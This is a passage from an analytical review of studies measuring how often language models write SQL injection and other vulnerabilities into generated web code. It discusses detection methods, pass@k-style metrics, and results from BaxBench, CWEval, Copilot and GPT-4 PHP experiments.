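A taint analyser needs a list of which functions in each library return untrusted data, which are sinks and which make data safe. Somebody has to write that list, and tool makers have the most reason to do so for popular libraries. To flag the R query from the first example, an analyser needs an R parser, an entry marking `dbGetQuery` as a sink and a description of how the web framework delivers a visitor's text. If any of these is missing, the analyser raises no alarm, and a study that counts alarms records the program as safe.

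Detection is difficult even for PHP, one of the most common languages on the web. The version of CodeQL that Cocenzo and Bento used can't analyse PHP, and SonarQube found no injections in any language, so their finding of no SQL injection in PHP depends entirely on Semgrep. Before revision, Semgrep flagged 11% to 31% of each model's PHP programs, compared with 69% to 86% of the Python programs. The PHP programs may have been safer, or Semgrep's rules for PHP may be less thorough. The researchers didn't check the programs by hand, so there is no way to tell.

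An analyser with too few rules for one language can even reverse a comparison between languages. For example, if 20% of a model's Python programs and 60% of its R programs are vulnerable to SQL injection, and the analyser catches 80% of the flaws in Python but only 15% in R, it will report rates of 16% for Python and 9% for R. R will look safer even though its true rate is three times as high. Researchers can detect this problem by planting known flaws in programs in each language and measuring how many the analyser finds.

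Exploit tests avoid most of this difficulty, because the same web request can attack a page written in Python, R or Bash. But they need a running copy of every stack, which takes enough work to affect which stacks researchers choose. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) adapted 91 prompts from earlier security datasets so that they could run the answers. The original mailing-list prompt used MySQLdb, a driver that needs a database server. Fu's team replaced it with `sqlite3`, which needs only a file, and made similar changes to the other database prompts. This is sensible for a general benchmark, but it also changes the placeholder from `%s` to `?`, which could remove the difficulty that a study of unusual combinations is meant to test.

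### Why security needs a test of function

SQL injection can't succeed against a page that crashes before it reaches the database. Fu and colleagues show an example in which a model trained for security added only comments to the prompt, and the usual security score counted the resulting program as secure. That score was the share of unique, compiling programs that were secure. Removing duplicates also distorts the score, because a model that generates nine identical vulnerable programs and one secure one scores 50%, although a developer would get the secure one only a tenth of the time.

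Requiring programs to work as well as be secure can greatly lower published scores. The same trained model scored 71.91% on the old measure but only 29.14% with this requirement. Fu's team still judged security with analysers, and Tessa and colleagues regard 29.14% as an upper bound because more analysers would find more flaws. But false alarms from those analysers would also lower the score, so 29.14% isn't a strict bound.

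Dai and colleagues examined programs that stopped working after developers applied a security technique to the model that generated them. In one set from DeepSeek-Coder, they attributed 60% to 92% of these cases, depending on the technique, to the removal of code related to the vulnerability. One such program was supposed to create files containing random digits, but only the imports and an empty function were left. Earlier studies had often missed this because they measured security on one set of tasks and function on another, so they didn't check whether the secure programs worked.

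*CWEval* (2025), a benchmark by Peng, Cui and colleagues, tests each generated program for both correct behaviour and security. It has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 CWE weaknesses. The model receives the imports, the first line of a function and a comment describing what the function should do. The operation described carries a security risk, but the comment doesn't mention security. One set of tests checks the function's normal behaviour, and another attacks it. For SQL injection, the attack test checks whether the data are still intact.

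Every task also comes with a secure reference solution, which must pass both sets of tests, and an insecure one, which must work normally but fail under attack. This requirement would have caught the `DROP TABLE` mistake on the mailing-list page, because the insecure reference would have survived that attack and shown that the test was useless. The tasks are single functions that mostly avoid third-party libraries, so CWEval provides little evidence about web frameworks or unusual database drivers.

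### The scores, worked out on ten programs

Suppose a model writes the mailing-list page ten times, with these invented results:

| Programs | Removes the right address | Resists the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 1 | No | No |

The three programs in the third row crash before they reach the database. The program in the last row converts the address to lower case, so it does not find `Ann@example.com`, and it is also injectable. The model scores 50% on a test of security alone, although only two of the ten programs both work and are secure.

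The standard measure of function is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs works. If n is the number of programs a researcher generates for a task and c is the number that work, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n all fail.

For secure-pass@k, which CWEval calls func-sec@k, Fu and colleagues replaced c with s, the number of programs that both work and are secure:

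secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

Here n = 10, c = 6 and s = 2. For k = 1, the formulas reduce to c/n = 6/10 and s/n = 2/10. For k = 3, there are 120 ways to draw three programs. Four of these draws contain no working program, and 56 contain no program that is both working and secure.

| Measure | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 60% | 96.7% |
| secure-pass@k | 20% | 53.3% |
| Difference | 40 points | 43.3 points |

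Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, introduced this difference as the functionality-security gap. At k = 1 it is the share of all programs that work but are insecure. They also introduced the conditional vulnerability rate, which leaves out the broken programs:

conditional vulnerability rate = (c − s) / c

For the ten programs it is (6 − 2)/6, or 66.7%.

Benchmarks calculate pass@k and secure-pass@k for each task, then average each metric across tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the conditional vulnerability rate by adding up the programs from a group of tasks before dividing. A task on which the model writes many working programs therefore counts for more.

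If no program works, the conditional vulnerability rate is undefined, and Santos de Moura and colleagues leave the cell empty. Fu and colleagues set a related measure, the chance that a working program is secure, to zero in this case. A model may produce no working program for some tasks in an unfamiliar language, and a zero there could make code whose security is unknown look as if it were always vulnerable.

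The value of k affects what a result means. If 5 of 100 programs are working and secure, secure-pass@1 is 5%, but secure-pass@50 is 97%. The model can evidently write the safe query but seldom does, which fits a learned bias toward unsafe code or an incomplete request better than missing knowledge. A model that scores near zero even at k = 50 probably can't write the safe form at all. In both cases, secure-pass@1 is the relevant score for developers who accept the first answer.

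### Broken programs can hide the model's habits

The conditional vulnerability rate can also mislead when safe code is harder to get right than unsafe code. Suppose a model tries the safe form in half of its attempts in every language, and all its Python programs work. Then 50% of its working Python programs are injectable. In Bash, where psql's notation is awkward, perhaps only 10 of 50 safe attempts work, compared with 45 of the 50 that paste the value into the query. The rate among working Bash scripts is therefore 45/55, or 82%.

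The model chose the safe form equally often in both languages, but most of its safe attempts in Bash were broken. For someone who uses the working scripts, 82% is the right figure. A researcher looking for the cause also needs the count of 40 broken safe attempts, because they suggest trouble with the notation rather than a tendency to choose unsafe code. Studies should therefore report all four outcomes, as in the table of ten programs, and examine a sample of the broken programs.

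### A crossed test for combination failures

To show that the combination itself causes errors, an experimenter first has to test each part separately. For a web page in R, this means asking the model for a working R database query with no outside input, a safe web page in Python, and a single R call that binds a value, which tests whether the model knows the database driver's notation. If the model fails any of these, its lack of that skill is a simpler explanation for the insecure page.

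The experimenter can then cross two languages with two techniques. The common technique could be binding a value, and the rare one could be an allow-list for a sortable column. These error rates are invented:

| Language | Common technique | Rare technique |
|---|---|---|
| Common (Python) | 5% | 10% |
| Rare (R) | 10% | 40% |

The error rates in three of the cells can be used to predict the fourth. Changing the language adds 5 percentage points to the 5% baseline, and changing the technique also adds 5, so if the effects add, the error rate for changing both should be 15%. Multiplying success rates, as in the login example, gives almost the same answer.

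The other common method adds effects on the log-odds scale, which is the same as multiplying odds. An error rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so each change multiplies the odds by 19/9. The forecast is then

(1/19) × (19/9)² = 19/81 ≈ 0.235

which corresponds to an error rate of about 19%.

The observed 40% exceeds these forecasts by 25 and 21 points, so the combination is harder than expected from its parts on either scale. A joint rate of 18% would count as a small combination failure on the additive scale but not on the log-odds scale. Neither scale is correct in general, so researchers should choose one before they see the results, and readers should trust an excess more if it appears on both.

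Small samples can also produce an excess by chance. With 100 independent programs in each cell, the 25-point excess has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so it would probably be real. It would take about 1,600 programs per cell to distinguish a 3-point excess from chance.

Those calculations assume that each program is independent evidence, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Santos de Moura and colleagues generated 100 programs per task from each of 32 models, 380,800 in all. They still treat their results for single weaknesses as observations about particular tasks, because several weaknesses have only one or two tasks. For a crossed test, ten answers to each of ten prompts would be better than a hundred answers to one prompt.

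The experimenter also has to separate broken programs from injectable ones. If 36 of the 40 failures in the bottom-right cell are programs that don't run, only 4 of the 64 working programs, or about 6%, are injectable. The model may still be failing on the combination, but the failure is in writing working code, and developers would notice it at once.

Contamination, meaning that test tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data, affects the cells unequally. SecurityEval took many of its examples from public documentation, and Dai and colleagues warn that models may have trained on them. CWEval is older than most of the models that Santos de Moura's team tested. Suppose leaked solutions lowered the Python error rate for the rare technique from 20% to 10%. The additive forecast would then be 15% instead of 25%, and 10 points of the apparent excess would be false. A leak that affected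 only the common technique in Python would raise the forecast and hide part of a real combination failure. New tasks, written for the experiment and kept private, are the best protection.

Santos de Moura and colleagues come close to such a crossed table by reporting the conditional vulnerability rate for each weakness in each language. The rate for careless checking of digital signatures, for example, ranges from 4% in Python to 73% in Go. The study can show that risk depends on the pairing of weakness and language, but it can't show a combination failure, because all five languages are common and the parts weren't tested separately.

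## Experiments that keep the task fixed and change the language or framework

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind, *BaxBench*. They wrote specifications for 28 small web applications, including a calculator, a login service, a forum and a shopping cart, and asked models to build each one in 14 frameworks across six languages, for a total of 392 tasks. Because each application stays the same across frameworks, the results can show how much the framework and its language matter.

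### How BaxBench tests a program

Each prompt names the framework, lists the packages the program may use, and describes the application in OpenAPI, a standard format for specifying which requests a web service accepts and what it returns. The applications are small, averaging about two kinds of request each. If an application has to store data, the prompt specifies SQLite.

For the calculator in Django, the testers start the model's program in an isolated container and send it `3 + 4 - 2`. If the answer is 5 and the program passes the other functional tests, they attack it. One attack sends program code instead of a sum, and another sends `10**10**10`, a number so large that computing it ties up the server. A program that passes the visitor's text to Python's `eval` function, which runs any text as code, gets the sum right but is vulnerable to both attacks.

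The tests only send web requests and inspect the files left behind, so the same tests work for all 14 frameworks. Vero and colleagues wrote the attacks by hand and refined them on solutions written by people and by GPT-4o. The attacks cover 13 weaknesses, with an average of 3.3 per application.

Testing with these attacks avoids the uneven coverage of static analysers. The team also ran Snyk Code, a commercial analyser, on 237 working programs by OpenAI's o1. It missed 64 programs that the attacks had broken. It also flagged 25 that the attacks had not broken, but only 7 of those flags were correct.

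The researchers tested 11 models from early 2025 or earlier. They generated ten programs per task with each of eight models, but only one per task with each of the three reasoning models, which were slow and expensive to run. They tested about 32,500 programs in total. The reasoning model o1 had the highest share of working programs, at 62%, but only 31% of its programs were both working and secure. The highest share that were both was 37%, from o3-mini. For a typical model, about half of the working programs were vulnerable to at least one attack.

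With one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a working program 56% of the time and a working, secure one 34% of the time. With five attempts, these figures rose to 68% and 43%, so the gap between them grew from 22 to 25 percentage points.

### Do less popular frameworks fare worse?

Vero and colleagues report that models struggle more in less popular frameworks. They chose a mix of popular and niche frameworks using Stack Overflow's developer survey and each framework's count of GitHub stars, which are roughly public bookmarks, in January 2025. Django had 82,100 stars and Lumen, a PHP framework, had 7,600.

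Star counts are a poor guide to the results. The chart of o1's performance starts with aiohttp, a Python framework with only 15,400 stars, and lists Django eleventh. The layout suggests that the frameworks are ordered by performance. If so, the rank correlation between performance and star count is about 0.09, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. This figure excludes Go's net/http, which is part of the standard library and has no stars of its own.

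The number of files a framework needs is a better guide to its ranking. Django, Rails, Nest and Lumen need several files to start a web server, and they occupy four of the last five places. The fifth is Actix, a Rust framework that needs only one file. In their detailed analysis, Vero and colleagues attribute the differences to the popularity of the language and the complexity of the framework, which fits the data better than their summary does. But even this explanation is hard to test, because PHP, Ruby and Rust each have only one framework in the data. Lumen's poor results could come from PHP, from Lumen's rarity or from the extra files. PHP is also common in web work.

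The researchers read 20 of o1's broken programs and found that many of the errors were trivial, such as returning the wrong response code, handling files badly or writing code that didn't compile. This surprised them because models do well on much harder algorithmic problems. One would expect such errors from a model that knows how to solve the task but doesn't know the framework's conventions.

Newer models have probably reduced this handicap. In August 2026, the Rails project reported that Claude Opus 5 had completed 58 of 63 runs in its test of coding agents, and Grok 4.6 had completed 52 (Ruby on Rails, 2026). The tasks differ from BaxBench's and completion doesn't measure security, so these figures aren't comparable with the scores above. They do suggest that 2026 models may not have o1's trouble with Rails.

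The few working programs in Actix and Lumen were reportedly also more likely to be vulnerable. If true, this would be good evidence that an unfamiliar framework makes models less careful, but the evidence is limited. The main chart covers only o1, which wrote one program per task, or 28 per framework for each version of the prompt. If 10 of the 28 worked and 6 of those were vulnerable, the rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 30 points.

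The vulnerability rate among working programs also depends on the mix of applications. Suppose every logging service a model writes is insecure and every login service is secure, in every framework. In an easy framework, 20 of each might work, giving a vulnerability rate of 50%. In a hard one, perhaps 6 logging services and 2 login services work, because a login service also needs a database. The rate would rise to 75%, although each kind of service was as secure as before. A fair comparison would use the same application, or at least the same weakness, in each framework.

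### SQL injection by framework

BaxBench's results for each weakness allow part of that comparison. This table covers the twelve frameworks in Go, JavaScript, PHP and Python. The percentages combine all 11 models, prompted without a security reminder, and count only working programs that could have had the weakness. Command injection lets a visitor run operating-system commands, and code injection lets them run program code, as in the calculator.

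| Framework | GitHub stars | SQL injection | Command injection | Code injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go: Gin | 80,000 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Go: Fiber | 34,800 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Go: net/http | none | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| JavaScript: Nest | 69,100 | 7% | 19% | 32% |
| JavaScript: Express | 66,200 | 4% | 18% | 40% |
| JavaScript: Koa | 35,300 | 3% | 19% | 44% |
| JavaScript: Fastify | 32,900 | 11% | 15% | 52% |
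| PHP: Lumen | 7,600 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Python: Django | 82,100 | 2% | 1% | 48% |
| Python: FastAPI | 80,300 | 0% | 1% | 42% |
| Python: Flask | 68,700 | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| Python: aiohttp | 15,400 | 0% | 1% | 14% |

SQL injection is uncommon in every framework, and it is no more common in the less popular ones. Lumen has the fewest stars and a rate that rounds to zero. The rate for aiohttp is also no higher than the rates for the better-known Python frameworks. In JavaScript, Fastify has the highest rate, but Koa, with nearly as few stars, has the lowest.

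Flask, FastAPI and aiohttp can all use Python's standard `sqlite3` module, so comparing them comes close to testing for overload, because the framework changes while the driver stays familiar. The injection rates show no sign that a less familiar framework makes the query less safe, but they are so low that a small effect would be hard to see. All three frameworks are also fairly well known, and Python is very familiar to models.

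*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025), which compares models' ability to recognise vulnerabilities with the security of their code, also lists SQL injection among the weaknesses that models avoid effectively. Command injection was one of the three most common weaknesses.

Almost all the injectable queries in BaxBench may come from one application, a forum. SQL injection was possible in 12 of the 28 applications, and the rate was 21% in the forum and between 0% and 3% in the other 11. A framework in which few of the generated forums worked could therefore have a low rate for that reason alone, so even Lumen's 0% isn't strong evidence that models write safer queries there.

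The rates in the other two columns vary more with the language than with the framework. Command injection appears in 15% to 19% of the relevant programs for all four JavaScript frameworks, and in none for the Go frameworks. This is probably because Go's usual function for starting another program takes the arguments separately and doesn't use a shell, much as a parameterised query keeps values apart from the command. JavaScript's popular `exec` function passes a single string to a shell. Go also has no built-in `eval`, so the insecure calculator isn't an easy option.

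### What happened when the prompt mentioned security

Vero and colleagues ran every task with three versions of the prompt. The first didn't mention security. The second asked the model to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities. The third also named and described the weaknesses each application might have. The researchers call this an oracle prompt because a real developer would rarely have such a list in advance.

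For two of the models, the results over all 392 tasks were:

| Model and reminder | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, specific | 38% | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, none | 22% | 23% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, general | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, specific | 30% | 8% | 62% |

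The specific reminder eliminated most of Claude's programs that worked but were insecure, but it mainly increased the number of broken programs and only slightly increased the number of secure ones. GPT-4o did better, with a rise in secure programs making up for about half of its drop in insecure ones. Some of the newly broken programs may just have been too cautious, for example by rejecting an input that the functional tests expected them to accept.

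The three reasoning models improved considerably with the general reminder alone, and attempts to secure their code broke less of its functionality. This suggests that written reasoning can help a model identify which attacks matter.

The effect also depended on the weakness. In a service that writes visitors' messages to a log, nearly every working program originally allowed log injection, in which a message containing a line break forges a new log entry. The general reminder reduced the rate only to 96%, while the specific one reduced it to 32%. In a service for downloading songs, a visitor could originally reach files outside the song folder in 73% of the working programs. That fell to 53% with the general reminder and 8% with the specific one. The models evidently had much of the knowledge needed to avoid these weaknesses but didn't use it until the prompt pointed to it.

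The reminders reduced SQL injection in the forum less. The rate fell from 21% to 17% with the general reminder and to 12% with the specific one, which named SQL injection. More than half of the problem therefore remained despite an explicit warning, though the usual defence, placeholders, is one of the best known in programming. Perhaps the forum needs something that placeholders can't handle, such as sorting posts by a column the visitor chooses. The rates alone aren't enough to confirm that, but it would be worth checking before calling these failures of memory or attention.

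The researchers also ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside OpenHands, a coding agent that can run its program and revise it, on 351 of the tasks. Without a reminder, the share of programs that worked rose from 53.6% to 59.5%, but the share that both worked and were secure fell slightly, from 32.9% to 31.8%. The proportion of working programs that were insecure therefore rose from about 39% to 47%. With the specific reminder, using the agent raised the share that both worked and were secure from 35.4% to 39.0%. An agent may not test its own program against attacks unless it is reminded.

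### The same weakness in five languages

Santos de Moura and colleagues report much newer results on smaller tasks. They compared 32 models from seven families, with three successive versions from each family, on the single-function tasks of *CWEval*.

In every model family, the newest flagship wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first flagship did. But some of the newest flagships' programs still worked and failed the security test, from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This gap between the share of programs that work and the share that are also secure is an awkward measure of progress, because it can stay nearly the same while a model writes secure, working programs far more often. Google's flagship went from 69% working programs to 94%, and the share that were also secure rose from roughly 38% to 66%, so the gap shrank only from about 31 percentage points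 to 28.

With 50 attempts per task, the gap was smaller in every family, unlike in BaxBench with five attempts. So for many tasks, the models can write the secure version but don't reliably do so on the first attempt.

The differences between languages were often much larger than those between model versions. In one task, the program must check a signed token, a piece of text that a website gives a visitor as proof of identity. The token names the algorithm used to sign it, and a secure program accepts only the algorithm it expects. Among working programs, 73% of those in Go and 71% of those in C failed this test, compared with 4% of those in Python.

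The researchers read some of the programs and found the reason in the library. In Go, C and JavaScript, the insecure programs checked the signature with the right key but accepted any algorithm from the same family. The Python library refuses to decode a token unless the programmer specifies the algorithm, so nearly every program contained something like this:

```python
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])
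```

The model didn't need to recall the rule, because the program wouldn't work without it. The fault is also less serious than SQL injection, since an attacker would normally still need the key.

For unsafe deserialisation, meaning turning stored text into program objects without checking what the text can create, Python came out far worse. Its working programs failed 80% of the time and JavaScript's never did. The task involves YAML, a text format often used for settings. Python's YAML library offers these two calls, among others:

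```python
yaml.load(text, Loader=Loader)   # unsafe with the loader in the prompt
yaml.safe_load(text)             # builds only plain data
```

The prompt's first lines imported the unsafe `Loader`. Most programs used it, and all of those were insecure, while the one in five that called `safe_load` were all secure. The JavaScript programs used a YAML loader that is safe by default. The 80% insecurity rate is therefore partly a result of the prompt's wording and shouldn't be read as a general rate for Python. An unsafe import at the top of a file in an existing project could have the same effect.

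The ranking of the two languages reverses when the task is to evaluate a mathematical expression. Python's standard library can parse an expression without running it, and the Python programs usually did this. JavaScript's standard library has no such parser, so most of the JavaScript programs used `eval` or a similar function.

The lack of a convenient call can even make generated code safer, as it did for archive extraction. An archive may contain a file whose name leads outside the intended folder, so the program should check every name. The prompts for C and C++ included an example of extraction without this check, and the models copied it. The Python programs called `extractall` without a filter. For Go, the models had neither an example to copy nor a one-line function to call, and most of the programs they wrote checked the names.

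Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models follow the shortest path the language or prompt offers, whether or not it is secure. This summarizes the programs they read well, but they didn't change a library while keeping everything else the same. An experimenter could test the conclusion directly by replacing the unsafe YAML import in the prompt with a safe one and rerunning the task.

One case especially relevant to SQL injection is XPath, a language for querying XML documents. Almost all the insecure programs pasted a visitor's text into the XPath query, which is essentially the same flaw as pasting it into a SQL query. Insecure programs were least common in C++, where most programs avoided building the query from the input. OpenAI's newest models had solved the problem, but most of the working programs from Google's and DeepSeek's newest flagship models were still insecure. Evidently,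 even a recent model that avoids one kind of injection may not avoid a closely related one.

The other case is cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as code in someone else's browser. The defence is to escape the text before putting it on the page. Google's Flash models brought the failure rate close to zero in Python and Go, yet every working C program by Gemini 3.7 Flash was insecure. This looks very much like a combination failure, because the model could write the C program and applied the defence in other languages. But the defence is a single function call in Python and Go, whereas in C the model has to write the escaping function itself, and that extra work may be the whole explanation.

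### How language can matter and appear not to

Cannavale and colleagues used the same benchmark but concluded that language does little to explain differences in the results. They followed four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, and found that the gap between working and secure code changed in much the same way in all five languages.

Part of the difference comes from averaging. Cannavale's team calculated a single gap for each language across all weaknesses. Suppose programs in one language fail 5% of signature tests and 80% of YAML tests, while those in another fail 75% and 10%. With equal numbers of signature and YAML tests, both languages have an average failure rate of 42.5%, although their risks are very different.

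The studies also measured different things. A gap can shrink by the same amount in C and Python with each new version even if C remains worse. Their findings on how the gap changes largely agree, since Santos de Moura and colleagues also found that the overall gap developed similarly across languages within each family, although individual weaknesses differed.

The two studies still disagree somewhat. Across all weaknesses combined, Santos de Moura's team found that C had the highest vulnerability rate in 27 of the 32 models. C also ranked highest when they counted only the 15 weaknesses testable in every language, so an unequal set of tasks doesn't explain the result. In four model families, C improved the least, so its disadvantage grew. Cannavale's team generated only 10 programs per task, compared with 100 in the Santos de Moura study, and tested different model families, so they may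 have missed such patterns or their models may not have had them.

Average scores are little help in predicting whether code generated in a given language will have more or less SQL injection. A language's overall score gives almost no information about whether its usual database driver makes it easy to bind a value.

### How the five explanations fare

The best-supported explanation is that the safe call is sometimes missing or awkward to use. If so, a safer library should remove most failures, and the token, YAML and command examples all fit. This also explains large differences between languages that models know well, which rarity can't. But an extra line or two isn't always a serious obstacle. In BaxBench, secure programs had on average 5% more tokens than insecure ones. They were 10.2% longer in Express but shorter in Django.

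That comparison includes only programs that worked, so it leaves out attempts that failed because the safe form was too difficult. Claude's results with the specific reminder suggest there were many such attempts.

There is also good evidence that models leave out defences because nobody asked for them. Naming the weakness removed about two thirds of the log-injection failures and nearly nine tenths of those in the song service. A general reminder did much less, especially for models that didn't reason before answering, so the models needed help identifying the danger as well as an instruction to guard against it. This explanation fits the forum results poorly.

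Insecure examples in training data could explain why log injection is nearly universal. Its rate was close to the maximum in all five languages of CWEval and in nearly every model, and it affected 98% to 100% of the relevant programs in the twelve frameworks in the table, so it can't depend on how rare a stack is. But most programmers have never needed to strip line breaks from a log message, so insecure examples and a request that doesn't mention this step would lead to the same result.

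The PHP comparison is cleaner. Momeni's team found concatenated SQL in 91% of PHP files that contained SQL, yet almost none of the working Lumen programs was open to SQL injection. Lumen can use database tools from Laravel, a much larger PHP framework, and these tools bind values by default. The low rate suggests that the framework's conventions, or the training that follows pretraining, influenced the models more than the most common PHP habit did. Because few programs worked, the evidence is not conclusive.

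The two explanations, missing joint examples and overload, both predict more failures as the stack becomes rarer. BaxBench supports this for broken programs, at least in Actix and Lumen, but not for SQL injection. The explanations could still be right about stacks rarer than those in BaxBench, because even Lumen has thousands of GitHub stars, the database is always SQLite, and none of the tasks involves anything as unusual as a Bash script with psql.

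Models had even more trouble producing working code for a much less common pairing, cryptography in Rust. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) tested three models with two cryptographic algorithms and four kinds of prompt, and only 56 of the 240 programs compiled. Fewer compiled when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning (6.7%). The study didn't include the same tasks in a more familiar language, so its results can't separate the effects of Rust, cryptography and the combination of the two.

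Neither BaxBench nor the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues tests the parts of each task separately. When a model writes an injectable query in Fastify, their results don't show whether it never learned how Fastify programs usually bind values or knew and didn't apply it. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* does compare recognition of vulnerabilities with secure coding, and finds that models that are worse at one tend to be worse at the other. But this comparison is between models, and it doesn't vary how rare a combination is.

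Researchers could answer part of the question with programs already generated for BaxBench. For each model, they could compare a Lumen application without a database, the forum in Flask, and the forum in Lumen. The first measures whether the model can use Lumen, and the second whether it can protect queries in a familiar framework. If a model did well on both but still wrote injectable forums in Lumen, a few extra questions about Lumen's database calls would show whether it could produce the correct notation. With only ten programs per task, researchers would have to combine several models or applications to get a reliable answer.

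## How often prompted models write SQL injection into web code

In BaxBench, SQL injection affected at most 11% of the relevant working programs in any of the twelve frameworks compared above. Other researchers have sent models a fixed set of prompts, inspected the answers, and reported rates from zero to 100%. Differences between models explain only part of this range, because the tasks, languages and detectors also differ. In some studies, two detectors gave very different rates for the same programs.

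### Copilot and the mailing-list page

Soon after GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that completes code in a programmer's editor, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave it 54 unfinished programs in C and Python. Each could be completed safely or unsafely, and the researchers requested 25 suggestions for each. Three of the Python programs tested for SQL injection, with CodeQL as the judge. Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code*, later repeated the test with a newer version of Copilot. The table shows how many of the distinct, valid programs were injectable:

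| Task | Copilot in 2021 | Newer Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an address from a mailing list | 8 of 12 | 0 of 16 |
| Save a user's message | 12 of 25 | 19 of 27 |
| Handle a purchase of stock | 13 of 20 | 4 of 9 |

The overall share fell from 58% to 44%, but the mailing-list task improved completely while the message task got worse. Three tasks are too few to show a trend.

In Pearce and colleagues' tests, the message task had the lowest share of injectable programs, although Copilot's top-ranked suggestion for it was injectable. They thought Copilot did worst on this task, the only one written as a standalone function instead of a web page's handler, and suggested that it writes queries more carefully when the code clearly belongs to a web application. Their counts don't support this suggestion well, but the newer counts fit it better.

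The researchers also leniently counted a suggestion as safe if it pasted a value into a query but ended before running the query. They didn't check whether the programs did what the prompt asked.

Their most useful experiment used a shorter version of the mailing-list task. The file already contained a function that connected to a database through the MySQLdb driver, and a page that took an address from the visitor. Copilot had to write the function between them, which removed the address from all subscriptions. The researchers then changed one thing in the file at a time, in 16 different ways. These are the main results:

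| Change to the file | Injectable programs |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Names the author of a popular Python library as the file's author | 4 of 25 |
| Says "delete" instead of "remove" | 9 of 25 |
| Asks for the function "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Adds a comment saying "fixed sql injection vulnerability" | 12 of 25 |
| Misspells words throughout | 13 of 23 |
| Leaves out the comment describing the function | 13 of 25 |
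| Uses the `postgres` driver | 6 of 24 |
| Uses the `sqlite3` driver | 9 of 25 |
| Adds a safe database function above | 0 of 18 |
| Adds an injectable database function above | 17 of 18 |

With about 25 programs per row, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two rows is about 26 percentage points, so the effects of most wording changes can't be distinguished from chance. The differences for misspelling and for leaving out the comment slightly exceed the margin, but one such result in 16 comparisons would not be surprising.

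In the last two rows, changing one nearby function moved the rate from 0% to 94%. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion for the unchanged file already passed a value to MySQLdb correctly, so Copilot didn't need the safe function as an example of the notation. The nearby function mainly affected which of two familiar forms Copilot chose. This is expected of a model that continues the text it is given, and it resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that models copy the operations shown in a prompt.

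The rows for the drivers help show whether unfamiliar notation causes errors. Switching from MySQLdb to `sqlite3` changes the placeholder from `%s` to `?`, and the injection rate rose by 12 points, well within the margin of error. Copilot evidently had no great trouble with either notation. But all three drivers are for Python, and both placeholders are common in public code, so the trial provides little evidence about something like psql.

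The two rows about security shouldn't be applied to current models. Copilot in 2021 mainly continued code, so it was unlikely to treat a comment as an instruction. In BaxBench, by contrast, security reminders reduced the number of programs that worked but were insecure. The effect of nearby code may be more likely to persist in newer models, because they still read the surrounding file before they write.

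### 2,500 PHP sites by GPT-4

In *LLMs in Web Development*, Tóth, Bisztray and Erdődi (2024) had GPT-4 write whole PHP websites rather than complete single functions, where whoever wrote the rest of the file has already made most of the decisions. A program assembled each prompt at random from 171 tasks, 53 products and 100 visual styles, so one site might be a comment section for a makeup shop in a retro style. The prompts specified complete, deployable code in a single file with a MySQL database, and didn't mention security. GPT-3.5 then wrote a second file to create the tables and fill them with sample data.

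The researchers ran each of the 2,500 sites in a container and attacked it with Burp Suite, a commercial scanner for running websites. Burp reported SQL injection on 175 sites, or 7% of the total and 7.6% of the 2,293 sites that used SQL. They checked 50 of these reports by hand and confirmed 48.

A second method, a script that searched the source code for prepared statements, gave a far higher figure. It found them in only 1,143 sites, so about half of the sites that used SQL had none. Tóth and colleagues describe those sites as open to SQL injection, which is an overstatement because a site that just lists all its products can run a fixed query with no visitor's text to bind. The script can also miss vulnerable sites, because a site with one prepared query and one concatenated query still contains a prepared statement.

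The 7% is closer to the share of sites that an attacker could exploit through SQL injection, but its denominator includes many sites with almost nothing to attack. Tóth's team tested 50 more sites that the scans had cleared. They found one SQL injection that Burp had missed and judged about 33 of the sites too simple to exploit, for example because they took no user input or displayed no results. An attacker could seriously test only the other third or so. Of all the sites in the collection, 26% had some exploitable flaw. If a third of the remaining 74% were also complex enough to attack, about half of all the sites were, and about 14% of those would have a SQL injection.

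GPT-4 seems to have written safer PHP than the public code described earlier. About half of its sites with SQL used prepared statements, whereas Momeni's team found concatenated SQL in 91% of PHP files containing SQL. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a file can do both, but they suggest that the model didn't just reproduce the most common habit. The request for a single file probably made the task harder to do safely, because it discouraged GPT-4 from using a framework such as Laravel, whose tools bind values by default.

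### Tests by three security companies

Veracode, IOActive and Backslash Security have tested newer models. All three sell security products or services, so they benefit if customers think generated code is dangerous. This incentive is a reason to look closely at their alarming figures, and it makes their reassuring results on SQL injection somewhat more credible.

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers more than 100 models over four rounds of testing. Each model fills in the missing part of 80 functions, five for each pairing of four weaknesses with Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. A comment in each function describes what it should do but doesn't mention security. Veracode then checks that the program compiles and scans it with its own static analyser.

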